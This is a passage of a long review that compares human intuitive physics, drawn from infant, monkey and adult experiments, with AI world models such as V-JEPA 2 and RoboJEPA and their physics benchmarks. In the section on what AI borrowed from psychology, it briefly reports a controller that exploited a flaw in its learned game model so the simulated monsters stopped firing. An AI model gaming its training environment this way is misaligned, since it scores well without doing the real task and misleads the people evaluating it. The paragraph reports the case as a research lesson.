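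However, about a quarter of a second after the ball began to move, the monkeys' neural activity already predicted where it would end up. When this early prediction was wrong, the monkeys tended to make a similar mistake with the paddle. None of the networks predicted the endpoint this early. The monkeys may have jumped to a rough answer and then refined it by following the ball. But Rajalingham and colleagues warn that the early signal might mostly reflect the ball's starting position and speed.

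This is the best evidence so far that a brain represents the states in between when it predicts a physical event, but it isn't enough to show that people judge block towers by simulation. The hidden ball was actually moving, so the monkeys only had to track it in real time, whereas someone judging a tower has to predict events that haven't started. The experiment also didn't disturb the neurons, so it can't rule out that the monkeys based their choices on the early guess and followed the ball for some other reason.

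### Babies and impossible events

In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-old babies a screen that swung back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge. Once the babies had lost interest, the experimenters placed a box behind the screen. The screen then either stopped when it reached the box or swung all the way, as if the box had vanished. Babies looked longer at the full swing, even though they had already seen that movement many times. This suggests that they expected the hidden box to stop the screen.

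Later experiments used the same method to find out when different expectations appear. In Fischer and colleagues' summary, babies of three or four months treat objects as solid things that continue to exist, and by five months most can tell a liquid from a solid by how it moves. According to *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain*, by 11 months they can infer an object's weight from how far it squashes something soft. Expectations about support develop in stages. Babies first expect an object to stay up if it touches another at all, then only if it is on top, and later only if its middle is over the support. Mitko and colleagues see this regular order as a sign of an innate system for physics. The stages also look like a series of improving rules, since a physics engine that included gravity would predict that a box touching only the side of another will fall.

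Critics doubt that longer looking shows reasoning at all. Susan Rivera and colleagues argued in 1999 that babies looked longer at the impossible swing because it had more movement, which they prefer to watch. Baillargeon and her colleagues had tested babies with no box in the way and found no such preference, so this objection is not decisive. A deeper problem is that babies look longer after the event, so they may notice that something is wrong without having predicted what would happen.

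Two-year-olds' failures on a search task raise the serious possibility that babies can't predict where a solid barrier will stop a moving object. In 2000, Neil Berthier and colleagues rolled a ball behind a screen with four doors. A wall that stuck up above the screen showed where the ball must stop. Most three-year-olds opened the right door, but two-year-olds did no better than chance. If babies can make this prediction, two-year-olds should be able to use it to find the ball. Perhaps two-year-olds can predict where the ball will stop but have trouble using the prediction to guide a search.

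Ernő Téglás and colleagues (2011) showed 12-month-old babies four objects bouncing around inside a container, three of one kind and one of another. A cover then hid the objects, and one came out through an opening. When the objects had been hidden for only an instant, babies looked longer if the one that came out had last been seen far from the opening. When the objects had been hidden for two seconds, distance no longer mattered, and babies looked longer if the odd one out emerged. A model that simulates the objects' random movements predicts this change, because after two seconds any of them could have reached the opening. But babies could get the same result without simulating anything, by relying less on an object's last position as time passes. The experiment therefore shows that babies' expectations take account of time and movement, but it doesn't show how babies form them.

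### What would settle the question

Experimenters could adapt Cooper's rotation method to a falling ball. They would show people a still picture of a ball and some obstacles, ask where the ball will land, and flash a faint dot at an unexpected moment somewhere along the path the ball would take. If people simulate the fall, they should notice the dot fastest when it appears where their imagined ball is at that moment, and this location should move down the path as time passes. People who go straight from the layout to an answer should not show this pattern. The experimenters would not tell anyone to imagine the ball, so the pattern could not come from people following that instruction.

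The monkeys' game could test whether the brain simulates events before they happen. The ball would vanish soon after it started moving, and the monkeys would have to choose at once where it would arrive. If their neural activity passed through the ball's positions in order, but faster than a real ball could travel, the monkeys would be simulating its path in advance. Experimenters could then briefly disturb the activity partway through. If the monkeys use the simulation to choose, shifting the decoded position upwards should also shift their choice, in a direction that depends on whether the ball has a bounce still to come.

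## What mistakes about physics show

If people predict events with a noisy mental physics engine, blurred perception should mostly scatter their guesses around the right answer. It should not lead half of them to the same wrong path, or to judgments that contradict one another. Psychologists have found both of these mistakes, and supporters of simulation have replied by describing more exactly what the engine might leave out.

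### Curved tubes and dropped balls

McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) asked university students to draw the path of a moving object in several situations. In one, a ball rolled through a tube coiled like a snail's shell. Nothing pushes the ball sideways once it leaves the tube, so it rolls straight on, but many students drew it continuing to curve. Over half of the students had a misconception of this kind, including many who had taken physics courses. Across this and later studies, an average of about 36 per cent of people drew curved paths, compared with 49 per cent of those with no formal physics education.

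People make similar mistakes about dropped objects. A ball that someone drops while walking keeps moving forward as it falls. If the person is walking at 1.5 metres a second and drops it from 1.2 metres up, it lands about 74 centimetres ahead of the point where they let go. When McCloskey gave students a problem of this kind, about half thought the ball would fall straight down. In *The development of beliefs about falling objects*, Kaiser, Proffitt and McCloskey (1985) found that the youngest children expected a ball to fall straight down even when it rolled off a table.

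McCloskey explained these mistakes by proposing that people reason from a wrong theory of motion. *Intuitive Physics*, a 1983 article in Scientific American, compares it to a theory held in the three centuries before Newton. In that theory, setting an object in motion gives it an "impetus", which keeps it moving and gradually fades. A coiled tube would give a ball a curved impetus, so the ball would keep curving for a while after leaving the tube. Someone who thinks that carrying a ball gives it no impetus will expect it to drop straight down when released.

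A person who believed this would still have a world model, but its transition function would follow false laws and include an extra quantity, the impetus left in the object. The errors are therefore not evidence that people rely on habit rather than a model. They are a problem for the more specific claim that people's physics engine approximates real physics, because uncertainty about the ball's speed or position would not make the predicted path curve in the direction of the tube.

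But people don't apply the impetus theory consistently. When experimenters describe the coiled tube as a garden hose, people correctly predict that the water will go straight. In a 1981 study, students drew the path of a ball that had come loose from a pendulum, and only 11 per cent drew what the theory predicts. Hecht and Bertamini (2000) found that up to half of people thought a thrown ball keeps speeding up after it leaves the hand, when its impetus should already be fading. People seem to have a collection of separate beliefs about motion, and may bring up impetus mainly to justify an answer they have already given.

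### Drawing a path and catching a ball

Supporters of simulation reply that a drawing is a poor test of what someone can predict. *Consistent Physics Underlying Ballistic Motion Prediction* (Smith, Battaglia and Vul, 2013) proposes that people use biased beliefs when they draw or explain a motion, but accurate physics when they act on a scene. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that the classic errors are largely absent when people judge realistic, moving scenes.

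Some evidence supports this. In *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985) found that adults did better on the curved-tube problem when they saw the ball move. In *Infants' Sensitivity to Effects of Gravity on Visible Object Motion*, Kim and Spelke (1992) reported that adults think an object falling from a moving carrier looks natural only if it curves forward. Many of the same adults would get that path wrong on paper. In *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, people were more accurate when they had to catch a real ball coming out of the tube.

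The most thorough test is a later paper by Smith, Battaglia and Vul, *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*. Students watched a ball swinging on a cord. In one task they moved a bucket to catch the ball after a knife cut the cord, and in another the bucket stayed still and they chose when to cut. The screen hid the ball's fall in both. Finally, they drew the ball's path on four still diagrams. All three tasks depend on the same two equations:

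$$x(t) = x_0 + v_x t \qquad y(t) = y_0 + v_y t - \tfrac{1}{2}\,g t^2$$

x and y are the ball's horizontal and vertical position t seconds after the cut, (x₀, y₀) is its position at the cut, and v_x and v_y are its horizontal and vertical speeds at that moment. If the string is cut at the top of the swing, the ball is momentarily still, so it drops straight down. The ball moves fastest at the bottom, where its speed on a real pendulum with the same timing would be about 2.3 metres a second. If it were cut loose there and the bucket were a metre below, it would land about a metre further along.

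A model used these equations, with some noise and some uncertainty about the pendulum's distance. Its predictions correlated at 0.99 with where the students put the bucket on average and at 0.998 with where their released balls landed. It also predicted their errors, such as placing the bucket too close to the middle of the screen. It fitted 24 of the 32 students better than any of four rival rules, one of which was based on impetus. Yet only seven of the 32 drew paths that were even roughly right. None of the eight students whose catching and releasing better fitted a rival rule drew paths that matched that rule.

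So the same person can use good physics for one task and bad physics for another, but seeing movement does not explain the difference. In a second experiment, Smith and colleagues had 67 other students draw the ball's path on a computer, and about half of them saw the pendulum swing first. Those who did had a better idea of the ball's speed at the bottom, but they were no more likely to draw the correct curve. When the ball was released at the top of its swing, only 6 per cent of those who saw the motion drew the correct straight drop, compared with 24 per cent of those who saw a still picture. Hecht and Bertamini also found that people's mistaken beliefs about thrown balls still appeared when they watched animations of shallow throws.

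The reply therefore works for catching and releasing, but the encyclopedia overstates it. Smith and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people simulate when they need a precise answer, as when getting a ball into a bucket, and reason in words when a rough direction seems good enough. The model's close fit also doesn't show that people simulate step by step, since it calculates the landing point directly from the equations.

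### Two events judged likelier than one

A person can misjudge a single event and still have judgments that fit together. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2020), in *Broken Physics*, found that people's physical judgments don't always do so. Their test relies on a basic law of probability:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

Anyone who estimates chances by counting imagined runs will automatically obey the law that two things together can't be more likely than either one alone. If a ball lands on the grass in six runs out of ten, it can't be hit and then land on the grass in seven of them. People break this law in other settings. In an example from 1982, 85 per cent of people thought a politically active woman called Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

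In the physical version, 60 people watched 0.7-second clips in which a pink sphere fell towards a hole in a field and a cannonball flew across its path. Each clip stopped before the two could meet. People saw eight of the scenes twice, once to estimate the chance that the sphere would end up on the grass, and once to estimate the chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass. On average, 72 per cent of people rated the two events together as more likely than the sphere ending up on the grass.

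Some people might have taken the longer question to mean "if the cannonball hits the sphere, how likely is it to end up on the grass?", so Ludwin-Peery and colleagues repeated the test on another 180 people. A third saw the original question, and the rest saw one of two new wordings, one of which asked how likely it was that "both will happen". The wording made no difference. They then showed 100 people three new kinds of scene, and the error appeared in all of them.

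| Scene | Average estimate for one event | Average estimate for both |
|---|---|---|
| Cannonball and falling sphere | 37% | 45% |
| The same, with three wordings | 39% | 47% |
| Two balls flying towards a bucket | 33% | 43% |
| One ball that may bounce off a backstop into a tube | 31% | 35% |
| Still tower with one block of unknown weight | 40% | 45% |

The tower is the clearest evidence against the "if" reading. If people had been judging whether it would stay up *if* the unknown block was heavy, their answers should have been well above 50 per cent.

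Random noise can't explain the pattern either. Someone who runs a few fresh simulations for each question will sometimes rate the pair higher by chance, but this should not raise the average in scene after scene. A bias in how people turn their simulations into an estimate might explain it, for example if they pull their estimates towards 50 per cent more strongly for complicated events. However, *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* reports that some other physical scenes did not produce the error.

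The same group extended its criticism in *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2021), work it had first presented at a conference in 2019. The paper argues that three experiments contradict three commitments that any simulation theory must make. An engine that moves objects step by step has to keep track of which object is which, but people in one experiment often failed to do so. An engine also produces events in the order they would happen, but people in another experiment often reversed the order. The third experiment, the one with the cannonball, challenges the idea that people estimate probabilities by pooling simulation runs.

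Supporters of simulation can explain the first two results more easily, because a person could run a sound simulation and then forget which ball was which or what happened first. This forgetting would not make two events together seem more likely than one of them alone.

### Leaving the cannonball out

Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, pointed out that the law of probability protects only people who simulate the whole scene for both questions. The question about the grass doesn't mention the cannonball, so some people may never set it moving in their heads. Let H be a hit, G the sphere landing on the grass, and S the chance that a person simulates the cannonball without a prompt. Then the judged probability of landing on the grass is

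$$P(G) = S\,\big[P(H)\,P(G \mid H) + (1 - P(H))\,P(G \mid \text{no hit})\big] + (1 - S)\,P(G \mid \text{no hit})$$

The longer question names the cannonball, so people always simulate it and arrive at P(H) × P(G | H).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sphere is right above the hole and the cannonball has a 90 per cent chance of hitting it. The sphere has an 80 per cent chance of landing on the grass if it is hit, but only a 10 per cent chance if it isn't. The probability that it is hit and lands on the grass is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Someone who simulates everything gets 0.73 for landing on the grass alone, which is slightly higher, as it should be. If S is 0.87, however, the average judgment for the grass alone falls to about 0.65, so the sphere seems more likely to be hit and land on the grass than to land on the grass at all.

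The error should disappear when the sphere starts over the grass, because it will probably land there whether or not anyone thinks about the cannonball. Bass and colleagues registered this prediction in advance and tested it on 60 people with 15 scenes. As predicted, the error was largest when the sphere started near the hole and the cannonball was heading straight for it. Over all 15 scenes, people rated the two events together as less likely than the single event, by six percentage points on average, but in the four scenes most like the original ones they rated them as nine points more likely.

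The model took most of its probabilities from people's answers to separate questions. Its only adjustable number, S, came out at 0.87, and its predictions for the 15 differences then correlated with people's at 0.91. The theory, which began as a reply to a critic, does well here because it explains both where the error occurs and where it doesn't. The data can't show whether 87 per cent of people simulate the cannonball every time or everyone does so 87 per cent of the time.

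The model also predicted little or no error in some scenes where people still made one, and Bass and colleagues tested only the cannonball. Partial simulation might explain the scene with a backstop, since the backstop isn't mentioned in the question about the tube. It seems less able to explain the tower, where nothing is moving at the start and the block of unknown weight is part of what people judge.

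Bass and colleagues suggest that partial simulation could also explain errors found in earlier studies. Someone who expects a package dropped from a plane to fall straight down may be simulating the fall but leaving out the plane's forward speed. Their account resembles the Just in Time model, in which people add objects to a simulation only as they need them, but in theirs the wording of the question affects what people leave out.

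### One moving object and filled-in hollows

People may leave things out because they can't include them all. Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman (2025) tested how many moving objects people can follow in imagination. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) report in *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* that people could follow only one.

If people can generally imagine only one object moving at a time, partial simulation becomes more plausible, because someone already imagining a falling sphere would have no capacity left to imagine a cannonball. But this limit is a problem for the best-known evidence for simulation. The engine that Battaglia and colleagues proposed moves all ten blocks of a tower at every step, and the blocks often fall together. People would have to imagine them one after another, treat several as a single object, or judge the tower in some other way. The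 engine's predictions could still closely match people's answers, but it would not describe how people reach them.

Another limit concerns the shapes of objects. A group that included Ullman used irregular polygons to test whether people predict collisions by replacing objects with simpler shapes, as game engines do. In the main experiment, 178 people watched one polygon move towards another. The second polygon then vanished, and people pressed a key when they thought the two had touched. The clips in each pair had the same true collision time, but the moving polygon would reach a hollow in one and an outward bulge in the other. Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Modeling the Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning*.

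On average, people responded 31 milliseconds earlier for hollows, as if the hollows were partly filled in. In another experiment, 50 people looked for small changes to a polygon and were worse at noticing a triangle added inside a hollow than one added to a bulge. Random noise in perception would not produce this difference between hollows and bulges.

People evidently fill in a shape's hollows only slightly and keep most of its outline. Gizdov and colleagues calculated that filling in every hollow completely, as if stretching a rubber band round the shape, would make the effect over 400 milliseconds larger than the one they measured. The effect also grew from 21 to 53 milliseconds as the time to the collision increased. A rough shape that stays the same doesn't explain this growth by itself. People had to remember the hidden polygon for longer when the collision came later, so a fading memory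 of its outline may be part of the explanation.

### Short simulations and quick rules

Other researchers accept that people sometimes don't simulate at all, and try to predict when. Li and colleagues showed 42 students pictures of cups containing marbles and asked how far each cup would have to tilt before a marble fell out. The 54 kinds of picture varied in the shape of the cup, the shape and size of the marbles, and how full the cup was. People overestimated angles below about 65 degrees, by about 8 degrees on average, and underestimated larger ones by about 10.

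Li and colleagues propose that people imagine the cup tilting at a steady speed, so that larger angles take longer to simulate, and switch to a rule when the simulation would take too long. Their rule adds up weighted features of the picture:

$$J = \omega_1 s_1 + \omega_2 s_2 + \omega_3 s_3 + \omega_4 s_4 + b$$

J is the judgment and b is a constant. The four values of s describe the cup's shape, the marbles' shape, their size and the filling height, and each ω is the weight of one feature. The researchers set these weights using the true angles rather than people's answers. Below the boundary, a noisy physics engine matched people well, with a correlation of 0.89. Above it, the engine's errors grew and the rule did better, with a correlation of 0.84. Over all 54 conditions, the mixture did best:

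| Model | Correlation with people | Typical error in degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 0.77 | 17.5 |
| Rule only | 0.73 | 12.1 |
| Simulation up to 68 degrees, then the rule | 0.83 | 10.0 |

The evidence for an actual switch is weaker than it looks from the table. People who are unsure of an answer tend to guess closer to the middle of the range, so they overestimate small angles and underestimate large ones. A single method with this bias could produce both halves of the pattern. Li and colleagues also chose the boundary and other settings using all the data, so they didn't test the mixture on new cases. They didn't measure how long people took to simulate each cup, and they leave open whether people start a simulation and give up, or judge from the picture that it would take too long.

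Felix Sosa, Samuel Gershman and Ullman (2025) propose a closer mixture in *Blending simulation and abstraction for physical reasoning*. In Gizdov and colleagues' summary, people may combine simulation and abstraction depending on the task and the state of the scene. Someone might imagine a marble bouncing through a few pegs until it drops into a closed pipe, then conclude without further simulation that it will come out at the other end. This would explain the finding in *Physical predictions over time* that a simulation model fits most predictions about a ball on a table but fails when the layout alone gives the answer. It would also account for many of the cases that Davis and Marcus raised against simulation, because people could stop simulating whenever a general rule applied.

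### What would settle the question

In a talk at Pramod and Kanwisher's 2026 symposium, Ullman listed four approximations that a mental physics engine might use: crude object shapes, partial simulation, a limit on the number of objects, and imagery that fills in details only on demand. A theorist who can also appeal to noise, small numbers of simulation runs and a switch to rules can explain nearly any mistake after seeing it. The theory can still be refuted, but only if its supporters specify the limits before they look at the errors. Partial simulation has come closest to meeting this condition, because Bass and colleagues predicted in advance which scenes would produce no conjunction error.

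A small change to their experiment would test partial simulation. Before asking how likely the sphere is to end up on the grass, the experimenters would remind people that the cannonball might hit or miss it. According to the model, mentioning the cannonball makes people simulate it, so the error should disappear. If people still rated the two events together as more likely than the sphere ending up on the grass, and by as much as before, partial simulation would not be the explanation.

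To test the mixed accounts, experimenters could measure in one task how long each person can keep an imagined object moving before losing track of it, then use that measurement, without adjusting it, to predict the angle at which the same person switches to a rule when pouring marbles. If the two were unrelated, the boundary at 65 degrees would describe the data rather than mark a limit on simulation.

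Refuting the whole theory would take a scene in which none of the proposed limits applies. For example, one round ball would leave a short curved tube in full view, and people would have a moment to place a cup where it was about to arrive. They would have no second object to leave out, no hollow to fill in and no long path to follow, and the task would clearly require precision. If most people still placed the cup to one side, where a curving ball would go, no approximation on Ullman's list would explain the error. Supporters of simulation would then have to accept either that people's mental physics engine follows the wrong laws or that people weren't using one.

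## Why AI researchers take human world models as a template

Many AI researchers want machines that predict in roughly the way people do, even though people's mental physics may leave out much of a scene or follow the wrong laws. When Meta announced V-JEPA 2, a system that learns from video and can control a robot arm, it argued that people use a world model to imagine what might happen before they act, and that AI agents should learn to do the same.

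### Four arguments for a world model

A machine can learn to act by trial and error alone, keeping only cached values. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) explains what such a machine would gain from a world model.

The most obvious advantage of a model is that a learner needs fewer real trials, because it can also learn from simulated steps. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook gives the example of a program looking for the shortest way through a small maze. Without simulated steps, the program takes about 25 runs to get close to the best route. With 50 simulated steps for every real one, it takes about three. Simulation reduces the real experience needed, but not the computation. It works so well here partly because the maze is easy to model, since trying a move once is enough to learn where it always leads.

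A model also lets a machine test dangerous actions without taking them. A self-driving car, for example, could use one to predict what would happen if it drove off a cliff. But a learned model tends to be least accurate where experience is scarce, so a car that has never gone off a cliff may predict the result badly.

A world model also lets an agent keep what it knows about a task when the goal changes. In 2017, Brenden Lake and colleagues suggested some unusual goals for the Atari game Frostbite, such as getting the lowest possible score or only just beating a friend. Someone who knows how the game works can attempt these straight away. A program with cached values has learned only which moves raise the score, so it would have to start again. A full transition function is not strictly necessary for adapting to new goals, since a successor representation can also handle changed rewards.

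Finally, a system with a world model can answer "what if" questions. Oh's example is a photograph of a diver in mid-air. Viewers assume there is a pool below, expect a splash, and know what would happen if the pool were empty. A system can't answer every such question just by watching the world, because some depend on what actions do. If it only watches a street, it may learn that rain often follows when people carry umbrellas, but it would be wrong to conclude that handing out umbrellas makes it rain. To work out what would have happened if someone had acted differently, it also has to keep everything else the same, as people seem to do when they judge whether one ball caused another to go through a gate.

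A world model would give a machine these advantages even if people acted entirely out of habit. The human example matters mainly because it suggests that one system can do all of this after a modest amount of experience.

### What AI borrowed from psychology

Sutton's Dyna, introduced in 1990, trains cached values on simulated steps. Sutton described it as the old idea that planning means trying things in one's head, and credited Craik among others. But in its basic form, Dyna picks remembered situations at random and simulates one step from each, whereas a rat's replay follows a path from beginning to end. Sutton also offered Dyna more as a way to build learning machines than as a theory of human thought.

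Lake and colleagues, including Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, borrowed more of the content of human knowledge. They argued that machines should learn by building causal models and should have the knowledge babies seem to have early on, including expectations about how objects move and what other people want. They called this early knowledge "start-up software" and left open whether people are born with it. They didn't suggest that engineers copy people's mistakes.

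In "World Models" (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber started from the example of a baseball batter, who has to swing before having time to think about where the ball will go. In their program, one network compressed each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers, and a second network learned to predict the next list. A very small controller chose each action directly from the current lists, without comparing possible futures, so the program had a world model but did not plan with it in the sense used here.

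Ha and Schmidhuber also trained a controller entirely inside a learned model of a game in which monsters throw fireballs. At first, the controller exploited an error in the model by moving in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all. Adding randomness to the model made such errors harder to exploit, and the controller then did well in the real game. Safety testing inside a learned model is risky because a system that searches for good results will also find the model's errors.

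In a 2022 proposal, Yann LeCun asked how a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. His answer was that teenagers already know how the world works, mostly from watching it as babies. He proposed a machine with a fast mode that reacts and a slow one that plans, much like the two kinds of thinking the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described. According to *VJEPA* (2026), LeCun wanted the machine to learn to predict at several levels of detail and over several timescales, without having to reconstruct what its sensors would record. It would have no built-in objects or laws of motion, unlike the mental physics engine that Ullman and colleagues describe.

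The same year, Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind took an idea and a test from research on babies. Their program, PLATO, treated a scene as a set of separate objects and predicted what each would do next. After as little as 28 hours of video training, its prediction errors were larger for impossible events than for possible ones, on all five physical principles they tested. Similar programs that did not separate the objects did much worse. Unlike babies, however, PLATO was given an outline of every object in every frame.

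### Predicting descriptions instead of pictures

V-JEPA 2 puts part of LeCun's proposal into practice. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, which would take a person over a century to watch. During training, a program hides patches of each clip. An encoder turns what remains into a long list of numbers, and a predictor uses this description to predict the description of the hidden patches. Training reduces the error

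$$\left\| P(E(x), \Delta) - \bar{E}(y) \right\|_1$$

Here x is the clip with patches hidden, y is the full clip, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Δ marks where the hidden patches are. The bars stand for the sum of the differences between the two lists, ignoring their signs. The correct description comes from Ē, a slowly changing copy of the encoder. Without such a precaution, the encoder could reduce the error to zero by giving every video the same description.

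A program that predicts pixels has to predict every blade of grass, although nobody can know exactly how each will move. A program that predicts a more abstract description of the scene can leave out such details and keep the path of a ball. This resembles Balaban and Ullman's view that people can predict a scene without rendering it as an image. Predicting a description also saves time. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2, which works this way, takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for a comparable system that generates pixels.

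The first stage involves only observation, so the system can't yet predict the effects of a robot's actions. Assran and colleagues added a second stage, using less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and a record of how its hand moved. They kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor. It takes the current description, the position of the hand and a movement, and predicts what the description will be a quarter of a second later. The predictor is a transition function, although it gives a single next state instead of a probability for each possible one.

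To plan, the system encodes a photograph of the goal, such as a cup in a new position. It then searches for the series of movements whose predicted result is closest to the goal:

$$(a_1^*,\dots,a_H^*) = \arg\min_{a_1,\dots,a_H} \left\| \hat{z}_H(a_1,\dots,a_H) - z_g \right\|_1$$

The a's are the movements, H is how many steps ahead the system plans, ẑ_H is the predicted description after those steps, and z_g is the description of the goal. Suppose a description had only two numbers instead of about 360,000, and the goal's description was (5, 2). If one series of movements is predicted to end at (4, 2) and another at (2, 4), their distances from the goal are 1 and 5, so the system picks the first. In practice it tries many random series, keeps the best few, tries variations on those, and repeats. The robot makes only the first movement before the system looks again and plans again, so it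 can correct some errors as it goes.

In two laboratories that were not in the training data, V-JEPA 2 moved a robot's hand to within four centimetres of its target. It could also pick up objects and put them down elsewhere, but only when given photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the goal.

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) built a successor that needs only the final photograph. They trained versions with between 22 million and 8 billion adjustable numbers on data from 12 kinds of robot. As they used more computation for training, abilities appeared in a regular order. The system could first move the arm, then move it while holding something, then reach round an obstacle, and finally push an object towards a target. Pushing an object took about 100 times as much training computation as moving the arm.

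At first, larger versions were not reliably better at reaching around the obstacle. A hand that always moves closer to its goal gets stuck at the obstacle, so the system has to predict several steps ahead. But its training had covered only two predicted steps in a row. After Zholus and colleagues extended the training to ten, larger versions did better. A transition function alone was evidently not enough, because small errors grew when the system applied it repeatedly.

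They also tested two systems, π₀-FAST and π₀.₅, that turn a picture and a written instruction into movements without this kind of planning. The table shows how often each succeeded on a real robot.

| System | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, largest version | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π₀-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | 5% | 0% | 53% |

RoboJEPA did better than the other two systems on the two simpler tasks and worse on the hardest. Zholus and colleagues warn that the systems are not directly comparable, because they had different training and received their goals in different forms. The other two may have failed at lifting because the word "lift" was rare in their training data. The results show that planning with a learned model can work on a real robot, but not that it works better than going straight from a picture to an action.

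### Tests modelled on infant studies

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapted psychologists' method of comparing babies' reactions to possible and impossible events. The test covers four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their form, move along unbroken paths and don't pass through one another. Each scene comes in four versions. One scene shows a silver ball rolling down a path, with or without a brick obstacle, and either changing course or carrying straight on. The only possible versions are those where the ball changes course with the obstacle there or carries straight on without it. An AI system therefore can't succeed just by noticing an odd path or an obstacle.

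Bordes and colleagues had three people rate each of the 1,416 videos and used the majority rating. They asked language models that accept video whether the events were possible. For systems that predict video, they measured "surprise", the difference between what the system predicted and what came next. Guessing would be right half the time.

| | Main videos | Held-out videos |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.4% | 92.4% |
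| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Cosmos, a video generator | 49.4% | 48.8% |

The original V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on an older, simpler version of the test but only 54 per cent on the new version's main videos. The new scenes are more realistic, the camera often moves, and objects stay hidden for longer. Some systems may therefore have failed because they could not remember a hidden object, not because they lacked the principle. People also had the advantage of watching ten normal videos first. But Bordes and colleagues reported each system's best result from several attempts on the main videos, so harsh scoring is unlikely to explain the gap.

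*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports more recent figures from a different method. It tested whether the internal activity of video systems could be used to tell possible from impossible events, and found accuracies between about 55 and 68 per cent. These scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, because they measure whether the information is present, not whether the system uses it. The language models in the table are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do. Meta's *Physical Reasoning from Video* leaderboard keeps the answers to the held-out videos private so that newer systems can take the same test without having seen them.

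Even a high score would need careful interpretation. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains that measuring surprise relies on the assumption that a system with a good grasp of physics will make larger errors on impossible events. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) cautions that a benchmark score alone can't fully separate a grasp of physics from a general ability to model movement. Researchers who study babies face much the same difficulty.

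Answers about quantities can also be misleading. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on more than 3,300 questions that required numerical answers about videos. The systems relied more on remembered facts about the world than on what the videos showed.

### Simulation in steps and human-like shapes

Some researchers think that programs that generate video already contain a world model. In *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence*, Yue, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe such a program as a world model combined with a renderer that turns the model's states into pictures. But they accept that in practice a single process both predicts and renders, so researchers cannot easily isolate the part that predicts.

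In Chain-of-Time, Wang and colleagues asked image generators to draw the intermediate steps of a simulation. They gave GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro five frames covering two seconds of a scene, such as a swinging pendulum, and asked them to draw how it would look two seconds later. The models drew the final picture either directly or after one or three intermediate stages. Smaller steps generally made the final picture more accurate in seven of the eight kinds of scene. Errors still built up over time, as they seem to in human simulation.

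Chain-of-Time also did better than a method that reasoned in words and chose among several direct predictions, so the benefit doesn't seem to come just from extra computation. These results show that the programs can predict a short interval better than a long one and can use their own intermediate results, but not that they simulate in steps without being asked.

Seven programs trained to outline objects showed another similarity to people, one they weren't trained to have. Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues (2026), in *Towards aligned body representations in vision models*, gave the programs the experiment in which 50 people looked for small changes to a polygon. They measured how much each program's outline grew when they added a small piece to the shape. Like people, the programs responded less to pieces added inside hollows than to pieces added to bulges.

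The effect faded in larger programs and with longer training. Gizdov and colleagues suggest that people represent shapes roughly because brains, too, have limited resources. The comparison is loose, because they chose the threshold for detecting a change to match the human results, and the programs outlined shapes but did not predict collisions. But if the explanation is right, an engineer with enough computing power may have little reason to copy this feature of human vision.

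### Reasons not to copy people

The strongest argument against using human world models as a template is that AI systems have succeeded without being given an explicit simulator. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites gold-medal performance in a world programming final and computer-checked results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The same kind of system can still get simple questions wrong, such as how many mugs in a picture aren't steaming.

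Kelly and colleagues' benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy. The best five of the 18 models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then grouped the questions into sets of four similar ones and required a model to answer every question in a set correctly four times. The five models did this for 86 per cent of the sets on average. Each set requires 16 correct answers, and even a model that is right 99 per cent of the time would get all 16 right only about 85 per cent of the time.

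About 73 per cent of wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position, direction or path, or by miscounting. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with mathematical ones. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its score on the strict measure fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent for mathematical questions but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent for visual ones.

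These mistakes mostly arise when a model turns a picture into a description of what is there, before any prediction begins, so a better transition function would not correct them. The benchmark provides little evidence about prediction, because it contains no videos and only 16 of its questions are about common sense and everyday physics. It also consists of questions that some model had already got wrong, so it can show where errors remain but not how common they are in ordinary use. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90 per cent on the visual questions even on the strict measure, so the weakness may not last.

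However, a system without an explicit simulator may still have a world model. Oh distinguishes explicit models, which a system can run forward, from implicit ones, which are spread through what it has learned. Richens and colleagues' theorem also supports this view for idealised agents that succeed at long tasks. So although the success of language models is a good argument that AI systems don't need a built-in physics engine, it is only weak evidence that they can do without knowledge of how the world changes.

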